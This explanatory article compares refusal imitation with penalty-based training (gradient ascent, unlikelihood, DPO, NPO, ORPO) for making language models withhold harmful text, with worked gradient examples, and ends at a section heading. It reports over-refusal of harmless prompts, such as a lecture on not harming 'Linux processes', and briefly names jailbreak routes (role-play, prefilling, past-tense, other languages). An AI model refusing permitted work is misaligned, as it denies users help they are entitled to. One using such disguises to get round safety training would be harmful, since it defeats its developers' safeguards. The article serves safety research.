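# Penalizing harmful completions versus imitating refusals as a route to broader safety

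## Two ways to train a model to withhold harmful text

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to withhold harmful text, such as working instructions for a crime or abuse aimed at a group of people. The two basic methods are to train the model to copy example refusals and to lower the probability that it will produce example harmful answers. No training set can contain every harmful request or every way of phrasing one, so it matters how the model responds to requests left out of its training and whether the two methods differ there.

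### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

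where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Three tokens at one half each make a response with probability one eighth. Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and so moves these probabilities up or down. To make a model "withhold" a text is to make that text very improbable.

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts a model's parameters to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example of the resulting behavior. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplied the name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web page. A pretrained model continues text, including harmful text,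 and has no particular tendency to respond to a user.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same learning rule on different data. The model is trained on prompts paired with good answers and learns to answer similarly. Refusal imitation is supervised fine-tuning in which the prompts are harmful requests and the good answers are refusals.

Preference training uses comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

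In reinforcement learning, the last step of RLHF, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a reward model or a fixed rule. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, while RLHF also gives it examples of what to avoid.

### One request, two kinds of training data

In refusal imitation, a developer pairs a harmful request with a refusal and trains the model to give each token of the refusal a higher probability. For example, the developer could pair "What are the ways to steal money?", a request from *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), with "I can't help with stealing". The training data doesn't need to contain harmful answers.

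To apply a penalty, the developer pairs the same request with an answer the model should not give. In that paper, the model originally replied that the usual way is to exploit people who don't watch their finances closely. The developer marks this answer as unwanted, and training lowers its probability. Any part of a training objective that does this is a penalty term. Researchers often call such training unlearning, but a low probability for one answer does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge behind it.

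After unlearning, the model answered the question about stealing with "I'm not sure, but I'm pretty sure it's illegal," and a question about killing people with a row of hash signs. Both replies are harmless, but only the first is useful to the person asking.

### The case for each

A model trained to imitate refusals has to learn which requests to refuse, and requests are easy to disguise. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get past safety training, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, argue that disguised versions of a request differ greatly but lead to much the same answer. If penalizing that answer during training makes it improbable, the disguise should matter much less.

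*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the weakness with two requests to o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. Both asked for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly blunter about the aim. The wording determined whether o3 answered, although the information requested was identical. A single pair, picked as an illustration, can't show how often this happens.

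Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that harmful answers are cheap to collect, because users report them and testers can provoke them, while good answers often need people to write them. They add that if harmful tokens are highly probable to begin with, lowering their probability directly is quicker than raising the probability of good tokens until it is higher.

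The same paper contains the best evidence for the other side. Yao and colleagues concede that training on only harmful examples gives a model no information about what a good reply would look like, so the most a developer can expect is harmless output, which may be nonsense. They tried gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text, on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 1,000 batches of examples, it answered harmful requests with only whitespace, and in one failed run it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. They defend the method by arguing that one harmful answer can lose more trust than many good ones gain. That seems fair for a developer who can't afford better data, but rather less so for a product that people talk to every day.

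Refusal imitation gives the model something definite to say, and the example can include a reason or a safer alternative. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that even DPO, which has a refusal in every training pair, may never make the refusal very probable. DPO raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, and much of that change can come from making the harmful answer less likely. The training signal also weakens once the refusal is far enough ahead. They propose imitating refusals and penalizing harmful answers in two separate terms.

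The premise that harmful answers stay similar also has limits. Zhang and colleagues found that penalties worked poorly where the harmful content was diffuse. Two propaganda articles for the same position may share hardly any arguments, unlike two guides to building the same device, which share most of their steps. A user can also disguise the answer by asking for it in another language or in a code, so that it shares few tokens with the English text that training penalized. To prevent such a reply, a penalty would have to act on something more general than wording, and whether penalties do that is the main point in dispute.

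### Carry-over and its four tests

Carry-over means a reduction in harmful output on topics, wordings, languages or disguises that did not appear in training. Researchers test for it in several ways, and the results are best kept separate.

One test of generalization holds out whole topics. For example, a model whose safety training covered theft is asked about bombs, and Zhang and colleagues report a "ripple effect" from the first topic to the second. Another test keeps the topic but changes the request through rephrasing, role-play, or prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. A third changes the language. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) observe that preference-trained models tend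 to keep refusing in other languages but often comply when a request is put in the past tense.

The remaining test measures how much of the safety behavior survives when the model is fine-tuned again, on harmful data or on ordinary work. The requests need not be new. The first words of a reply are a poor guide to whether the behavior has survived. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning and picked out 32 requests for which it still assigned a probability above 0.9 to a refusal opening. On 22 of them, it went on to produce harmful content. Safety training that reaches little beyond the opening words is called shallow alignment.

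### What the usual numbers measure

The standard measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that get a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates may not be comparable. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request one time in a hundred. A tester who samples one response will almost always record the model as safe, while a tester who samples 392 responses and counts any success, as one published comparison did for one of its two attacks, has a 98 percent chance of recording a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues obtained a rate of 83 percent from Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 supposedly harmful requests, without disguising them, by sampling 50 responses per request at a very random setting.

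Judges also introduce errors. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems have the same true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about each of them 80 percent of the time. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge's mistakes lead it to undercount for one system and overcount for the other. This matters when comparing refusals with penalties, since judging a polite refusal is very different from judging gibberish. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that marked responses as harmful when they consisted only of a placeholder or an end-of-text marker. A model trained with a heavy penalty may produce a lot of such output. Rates are safest to compare within one study, under the same attacks and the same number of tries, and preferably after someone has read a sample of the answers.

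A model that refused every request, or printed only blanks, would have an attack success rate of zero if the judge made no mistakes. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), a common set of test prompts, attributes over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program, and gets a lecture on not harming "Linux processes or any other living being". Some papers combine the two measures, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) does by averaging attack success and refusals of harmless requests into one figure. This is convenient but hides which of the two changed.

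Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that refusal statements in the training data push models to rely on superficial cues, and that training only on the reasons for declining reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety. Penalties can also cause false refusals. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with one setting of DPO, it answered none of the undisguised harmful requests from its training set, but it refused 35.6 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. With plain refusal imitation, the model answered 16 percent of the same harmful requests and refused 4.4 percent of the harmless prompts.

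Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a given text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, and it is 2 if every token has a probability of one half. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on harmful answers to their training requests and found values of 1.80 for a comparison model with no added safety training, 1.82 after refusal imitation, and about 1.7 million after a method with a penalty term. Refusal imitation had made refusals more likely, but harmful text, once begun, was about as easy to continue as before. High perplexity on particular harmful texts does not guarantee safety, because a model may still express the same content in other words. In the trial by Yao and colleagues, the loss on harmful samples, which rises with perplexity, had passed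 60 after about 200 batches, but the model was still giving harmful replies.

Researchers mix harmless examples, called the retain set, into safety training to preserve ordinary helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary dialogues alongside 100 harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues gave harmless examples four fifths of the weight in their training objective. The choice of retain set can affect both helpfulness and over-refusal, so a comparison of two methods is hard to interpret when their retain sets differ.

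Few "penalty" methods use only a penalty. DPO and ORPO, both preference methods, raise the probability of a refusal while lowering that of a harmful answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares ORPO with two forms of supervised fine-tuning and finds that none of the three is best on every measure. OpenAI's output-centered training penalizes unsafe answers, but only after a stage in which the model imitates good ones, including refusals. Safe Unlearning, from Zhang and colleagues, adds refusal imitation and a retain set to its penalty. When they removed the refusal imitation, their models answered harmful requests with strings like "useruseruser". Their comparison of Safe Unlearning with refusal imitation therefore measures what a penalty adds to imitation, not what a penalty achieves by itself.

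## What each training objective does to the probabilities

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so lowering one raises at least one other. Any training that makes harmful text less likely therefore makes some other text more likely, whether or not its designers chose that text.

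Training tries to make a number called the loss small. The gradient on the logits gives the rate at which the loss would grow if each logit grew a little, and a training step moves each logit the opposite way. (Strictly, a step changes the model's parameters and the logits follow. The difference matters for carry-over.) Refusal imitation and the best-known penalties all use the same derivative. For a response $k$, let $g_k$ be the gradient of $\log p_k$ on the logits:

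$$(g_k)_i = \begin{cases} 1-p_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -p_i & \text{if } i \neq k \end{cases}$$

A step along $g_k$ makes response $k$ more likely. It raises the logit of $k$ and lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability. A step against $g_k$ does the reverse, so the most likely alternatives gain the most.

These formulas are exact when the model makes a single choice, as it does for one token. It is easiest to start with a model that chooses once among a few complete answers, then consider what changes when an answer is a hundred tokens long. Below, $y_s$ is a safe refusal and $y_h$ is a harmful answer to the same request $x$.

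### Imitating the refusal

Refusal imitation uses cross-entropy, the ordinary loss of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log P(y_s \mid x) = -\sum_t \log P(y_{s,t} \mid x, y_{s,<t})$$

The gradient of the loss for imitating refusals is $-g_s$. The loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks toward zero as the probability of the refusal approaches 1. Training also lowers the logit of each harmful answer in proportion to that answer's probability, even though the training data contains no harmful answers.

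Imitating refusals has almost no effect on the average per-token probability of a long harmful answer. Cross-entropy adjusts predictions only at positions in the training text. If the refusal starts with "I can't", training makes a compliant first word less likely, but it never trains the model on what should follow "Here is how". This fits the ripple-effect study by Zhang and colleagues, in which imitation barely changed the perplexity of harmful answers. A penalty on a harmful answer, by contrast, applies to every token in that answer.

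### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent takes the cross-entropy of the harmful answer and reverses the sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log P(y_h \mid x)$$

Penalizing a harmful answer means minimizing $\log p_h$, where $p_h$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Each gradient step lowers the answer's logit in proportion to $1 - p_h$, which is 0.7 when $p_h$ is 0.3 and 0.999 when $p_h$ is 0.001. The push is therefore strongest on answers the model is already very unlikely to give. The loss also has no lower bound, because $\log p_h$ goes to negative infinity as $p_h$ approaches zero.

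The idea comes from unlearning research, where researchers hoped that running training backward on some text would undo the effect of having learned it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Negative Preference Optimization* on a Llama 2 chat model that had memorized biographies of 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of them, forgetting was best after six steps and then got drastically worse. Adding a retain term did not prevent the decline. A developer could stop early, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

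Gradient ascent on harmful completions also doesn't specify which responses should replace them, so the freed probability goes to responses the model already favored. Researchers call this effect squeezing, and it can become extreme.

### Unlikelihood training

A gentler penalty appeared in 2019, for a problem that had nothing to do with safety. Language models of the time repeated themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia text and let it continue passages by always picking the likeliest word. About 44 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Their remedy was to choose a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens at each position and add the loss

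$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

to the usual cross-entropy on the correct token. The unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the passage, apart from the correct next word. This cut the duplicates to 28 percent. A further 1,500 updates, which included penalties on repeats in the model's own continuations, brought them to about 6 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

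For one unwanted token $h$, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}\, g_h$$

Unlikelihood training multiplies the gradient ascent update by the odds of the unwanted token. This lowers the token's logit by its probability, $p_h$, so the update shrinks as the token becomes rare, and the loss cannot fall below zero. Imitating a refusal also lowers the logit of a competing harmful token by $p_h$, but it lowers the logits of all the refusal token's other competitors too, whereas unlikelihood training raises them.

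Welleck and colleagues always combined the penalty with a likelihood term, which changes what happens to tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted. When the two terms have equal weight, the logit of such a token falls if the unwanted token has less than half of the probability and rises if it has more. Training with a penalty on one harmful wording can therefore lower or raise the logits of another, depending on how probable the penalized wording was.

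Penalties on malicious replies are about as old as the unlikelihood loss. Welleck and colleagues credit Tianxing He and James Glass with a related "negative training" method, also from 2019, against generic and malicious replies in dialogue systems. Li, Roller and colleagues applied unlikelihood to whole unwanted replies in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). When the second sentence of a pair contradicted the first, they penalized every token of the second. They used consistent pairs for the likelihood term.

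On test pairs, the average perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In one example, after a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" as the next line rose from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had said they did like running, the perplexity of the same line fell from 26.2 to 3.1. The training had tied the penalty to the meaning of the exchange rather than the words, which is an encouraging sign that penalties can generalize beyond specific wording. However, the likelihood term probably contributed to this result, and the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. The effect was much smaller in whole conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5.

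### Direct preference optimization

DPO came out of an attempt to simplify RLHF. RLHF maximizes a reward while charging the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about that problem. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Turned around, the result says that a model's probabilities imply a reward:

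$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that a person prefers one response to another at $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The term that depends only on $x$ cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

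$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_s \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_h \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

Writing $\Delta$ for the expression inside $\sigma$, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(g_s - g_h)$$

Here $g_s$ is the imitation term and $g_h$ is the penalty term, and both have the same weight, $\sigma(-\Delta)$. If the model makes a single choice, the parts of $g_s$ and $g_h$ that affect all other options cancel. The refusal's logit rises, the harmful answer's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit changes. With longer responses, this cancellation holds only up to the first token where the two responses differ. After that, DPO combines imitation of the refusal with gradient ascent on the harmful answer's loss.

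The weight starts at one half, when the model still equals its reference, and shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. It reaches 0.1 when $\Delta$ is about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, that takes a change of 2.2 in the log-ratio of the two responses, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it takes 22. A small $\beta$ lets training push the two probabilities much further apart. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their ripple-effect study, where Llama-3.1-8B ended with a perplexity of 2.71 on the harmful training answers when $\beta$ was large and about 1.4 million when it was small. Without knowing $\beta$, a reader therefore can't infer much about how strong the penalty was from the fact that DPO was used.

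Rafailov and colleagues also tested a baseline without the weight, which they call unlikelihood. It raises $\log P$ of the preferred response and lowers $\log P$ of the rejected one, so it is imitation plus gradient ascent, not the $\log(1-p)$ loss that Welleck and colleagues gave the same name. At full strength, its gradient is the DPO gradient with the weight held constant. They used it to steer the sentiment of movie reviews, but left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because its output there was mostly meaningless. In one sample from the appendix, the model's summary of a Reddit post about a woman who had not answered her texts starts with "girl" and then repeats the word "when" over and over. A second sample, about an accident at a funeral, does the same after a few more words. The baseline included an imitation term throughout, so training on good examples was not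 enough to keep a penalty that never fades from ruining the model's output.

The relative contributions of DPO's imitation and penalty halves probably change during training. In the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured at saved checkpoints whether each half was moving the model toward its final answers. On prompts resembling the training data, nearly all of that movement came from the imitation half. On prompts from a different collection, the imitation half contributed more early in training and the penalty half contributed more later, in both models they tried. Removing either half during the phase when it was moving the model away from its final answers made the model worse. The data concerned helpfulness, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmful requests. It is still some evidence that a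 penalty can matter more on prompts unlike the training prompts than on similar ones.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO is DPO with only the rejected response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues drop the preferred response from the DPO loss and rescale what is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P(y_h \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(y_h \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

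The gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight:

$$W g_h, \qquad W = \frac{2\,P(y_h \mid x)^\beta}{P(y_h \mid x)^\beta + P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)^\beta}$$

At the start, the model equals the reference, so $W = 1$ and the first step is exactly a gradient ascent step. The factor $2/\beta$ ensures this. As the harmful answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, $W$ falls toward zero. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability has $W = 0.18$.

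With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the weight falls much more slowly, but it still becomes small for long answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and training has cut the probability of each by a quarter. The probability of the whole answer is then about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ times its original value, and the weight is about 0.11, so a modest change per token nearly removes the penalty.

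In both DPO and NPO, the weight on each example's gradient shrinks as the model learns. In DPO, the weight depends on the gap between the two responses, so it can shrink because the refusal has become more likely, even if the harmful answer is as probable as before. In NPO, it depends only on the harmful answer, so training keeps lowering that answer's probability until it is rare, but does not train a replacement response.

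NPO's loss has a lower bound, but the model can still move far from its starting point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, for a simple two-class model with nearly unrelated training examples, that the parameters move away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent. Under NPO, the distance grows with the logarithm of that number, so collapse is slower but still possible. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In tests on biographies of invented authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that made the model forget 10 percent of the biographies to a meaningful degree while keeping most of its general ability.

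### Odds ratio preference optimization

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, approached the problem from the side of imitation. They wanted supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty attached, in one stage and without a reference model. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar{P}_s - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar{P}_s}{1-\bar{P}_s} - \log \frac{\bar{P}_h}{1-\bar{P}_h}\right)$$

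where $\bar{P}$ is a response's probability per token, a geometric average that equals one divided by the perplexity. *RainbowPO* (2024), which fits several preference losses into one framework, lists this averaging as one of the features that separate ORPO from DPO. Without it, $1 - P$ would be practically one for any response of normal length, and the odds would be no different from the probability.

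For a single choice, the gradient is

$$-g_s - \lambda\,\delta\left(\frac{g_s}{1-p_s} - \frac{g_h}{1-p_h}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is one divided by one plus the odds ratio of refusal to harmful answer. It shrinks as the refusal pulls ahead, much like the weight in DPO. According to Hong and colleagues, the denominators amplify the push when a response is unlikely, but the formula gives the opposite. The factor $1/(1-p)$ is 1.1 when $p$ is 0.1 and 10 when $p$ is 0.9.

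The ORPO paper used $\lambda$ values from 0.1 to 0.25 for its larger models. At these values, ORPO is mostly imitation, so comparing it with supervised fine-tuning tests the effect of adding a small penalty.

| Objective | Gradient on the logits | Loss bounded below? | Reference model? | Imitation term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal cross-entropy | $-g_s$ | Yes | No | Yes, nothing else |
| Gradient ascent | $g_h$ | No | No | No |
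| Unlikelihood | $\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}\,g_h$ | Yes | No | Not in the penalty; normally added |
| DPO | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)(g_s - g_h)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to the harmful answer |
| NPO | $W g_h$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| ORPO | $-g_s - \lambda\delta\left(\frac{g_s}{1-p_s} - \frac{g_h}{1-p_h}\right)$ | Yes | No | Yes, as a full separate term |

### One training step on four answers

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in four ways. It refuses with probability 0.40, gives the harmful content in wording A with probability 0.30, gives the same content in wording B with probability 0.20, and says something else with probability 0.10. The training data contains the refusal and wording A but not wording B, which stands for all the harmful completions the developer did not collect.

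Gradient ascent on A with a step of size 1 changes the four logits by +0.4, −0.7, +0.2 and +0.1. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the unnormalized probability by $e$ to that number, so the four unnormalized probabilities become 0.597, 0.149, 0.244 and 0.111. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.101, gives the new probabilities. The other rows are calculated the same way, with $\beta = 1$ for DPO and $\lambda = 0.1$ for ORPO.

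| After one step | Refusal | Wording A | Wording B | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Imitating the refusal | 0.605 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.075 |
| Gradient ascent on A, or NPO | 0.542 | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| Unlikelihood on A, penalty only | 0.466 | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.102 |
| DPO | 0.578 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.088 |
| ORPO | 0.626 | 0.169 | 0.132 | 0.073 |

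Gradient ascent lowers A's probability the most but raises B's. Unlikelihood also raises B's, though by less. Imitation lowers B's probability even though B is not in the training data, because raising the refusal's probability takes some away from B. DPO does not change B's logit, and B's probability falls only because the refusal gains more probability than A loses. The ORPO row is close to the imitation row, as expected with a small $\lambda$. The sizes of these changes are weak evidence about which method is better in practice, since a developer would tune the step size and weights for each. The direction of B's change is better evidence, and it suggests that penalties are a bad way to get carry-over.

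### What shared features change

The table treats the four logits as independent. In a real model they depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one answer's logit also moves the logit of any answer that the model computes in a similar way. Suppose A and B share internal features, so that 0.8 of each one's update also reaches the other. Under gradient ascent, B's own change was +0.2, and A's update adds 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56, for a total of −0.36. A's total is −0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.54. The new probabilities are 0.584 for the refusal, 0.171 for A, 0.137 for B and 0.108 for the rest.

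The same penalty that previously raised B from 0.200 to 0.222 now lowers it to 0.137. In this example, B falls when the overlap share is above about 0.18 and rises when it is below. Penalizing one harmful answer can therefore make another less likely or more likely, and the sign of the gradient does not determine which.

The same is true of imitation. If A and B share features as before, imitating the refusal lowers B to 0.113. If instead the refusal and A share 0.8 of their updates, imitation leaves A at 0.303, slightly higher than before training. This can happen in practice. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred replies from pairs collected by Anthropic, the rejected replies also became more likely, and some ended up more likely than the preferred ones. Both kinds were chatbot replies to the same prompts, so they presumably had much in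 common. In DPO, shared features can lower the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

Penalizing a harmful completion can suppress harmless text that overlaps with it. If A shares 0.8 of its updates with the harmless "other" answer instead of with B, gradient ascent on A lowers the probability of that answer from 0.100 to 0.059, while B, the harmful content the penalty was supposed to reach, rises to 0.229. A retain set helps to the extent that it contains the affected harmless text.

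How much training carries over to a new request also depends on its overlap with the requests used in training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a linear model to explain why gradient ascent is unstable. The model's logits are $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is a matrix of parameters and $x$ is a list of numbers describing the input. A training step on $x$ changes the logits for another input $x'$ in proportion to $x \cdot x'$, which measures how similar the two inputs are. This factor is the same for imitation and for a penalty. If $x$ is a plain request, $x'$ is a disguised version of it, and $x \cdot x'$ is a tenth of $x \cdot x$, then a step on the plain request changes the disguised request's logits a tenth as much as its own under either method.

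However, the two methods train on different inputs. At each token, the input is the request plus the response so far. Imitation trains on requests followed by part of a refusal, while a penalty trains on requests followed by part of a harmful answer. Halfway through a long answer, most of the input is the answer. If a disguised request gets the same answer, the input at that point is much the same, so the penalty should still apply. This is the ripple-effect study's argument for penalties, put in terms of gradients. If it holds, penalties should carry over well to disguised requests, but poorly when the disguise also changes the answer.

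In the ripple-effect study, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B various responses with the request left blank, recorded its internal state at the last token of each, and projected these states onto a two-dimensional map. Harmful and harmless responses formed separate clusters. This fits the idea that harmful answers on different topics share features, but such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and closeness on a map does not measure how much training on one answer affects another.

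## Where the removed probability goes during training

Penalizing one answer raises the probability of the model's other likely answers, and the most likely of these gains the most. Training repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, each time starting from the probabilities the previous step produced, so a small shift toward the most likely answer compounds. Whether a penalty makes a model safer therefore depends a good deal on what that answer is.

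### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this compounding the squeezing effect and worked out when it happens. They analyzed a model that makes one choice from fixed internal features. Under gradient ascent on a response $h$ with step size $s$, every other response $i$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{p_i^{\text{new}}}{p_i} = \frac{e^{s p_i}}{N}, \qquad N = p_h e^{-s(1-p_h)} + \sum_{j \neq h} p_j e^{s p_j}$$

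The penalized response always loses probability, and the most likely of the other responses always gains. Each remaining response gains only if its $e^{s p_i}$ is larger than $N$, an average weighted by probability. When the penalized response is likely, its small term lowers the average, and most of the others gain. When it is rare, its term barely affects the average. The most likely response then dominates the average, and much less likely responses lose probability.

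An example with four responses and a step of size 1 shows the difference:

| Response | Before | After a penalty on the favorite | After a penalty on the rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 0.700 | 0.581 | 0.791 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Third | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Rarest | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

In the last column, the favorite's probability rises by 0.091. The penalized response started with a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of the gain comes from two responses that do not appear in the training data. After five such steps, the favorite has a probability of 0.99 and the second response has 0.009.

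Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 options. Penalizing the most likely option moved its probability to the next few most likely ones. When they instead penalized an option with a probability of about one in 100,000, the most likely option gained probability and the next few lost it. Language models are prone to this second effect because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens and usually give most of the probability to a few.

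Suppose the most likely response in the table is a refusal and the second response is a harmful answer that the developer never collected. Penalizing the rare harmful answer then lowers the probability of the uncollected one from 0.25 to 0.18. If the first two labels are swapped, the same step lowers the probability of the refusal to 0.18 and raises that of the uncollected harmful answer to 0.79. On its own, a penalty on rare text makes the model's most likely response even more likely, which is a reason to apply it after refusal imitation rather than before.

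Even then, a refusal may be the most likely continuation only at the start of the reply. Halfway through a harmful answer, the most likely next token probably continues that answer, so penalizing an unusual wording there could make the usual harmful wording more likely.

The choice of penalty also matters because unlikelihood training barely affects a token that is already rare, whereas DPO and NPO initially penalize an answer at full strength even if it was rare before training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty only where the rejected response has become extremely unlikely, on the grounds that the model still learns from penalties on other rejected responses.

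### Following the probability in language models

DPO also contains an imitation term, and the responses it trains on are many tokens long, so the one-choice result may not hold in practice. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs at a time from two general chatbot datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words.

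In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO made nearly all the responses measured less likely, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the token that the model ranked first at each position. In one run, the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning raised the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

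The rephrasings are the most useful part of the experiment for judging whether the penalty carries over to new wording. None of them appeared in training, yet rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones. The penalty therefore affected more than the exact rejected wording, although that wording lost probability fastest. The rephrasings still answered familiar prompts, which is an easier test than new requests.

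Supervised fine-tuning on the answer to one training question also made that answer more likely as a reply to other training questions, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is a source of hallucination. If refusals spread the same way, the model would refuse more new harmful requests but also over-refuse harmless ones. Ren and Sutherland also found that rephrasings that kept an answer's format were usually more probable than those that kept its meaning. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning may teach format more than content, which would be a problem for refusal imitation because refusals have a very recognizable format.

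To test whether squeezing does real damage, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on preferred responses alone, winning 47 percent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 percent with Claude. Applied to safety, this method would mean training a model to give harmful answers before penalizing them, which few developers would want to do. Collecting the harmful answers from the model's own output should have much the same effect, because a model rarely generates answers to which it assigns low probability.

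### When the preferred response loses

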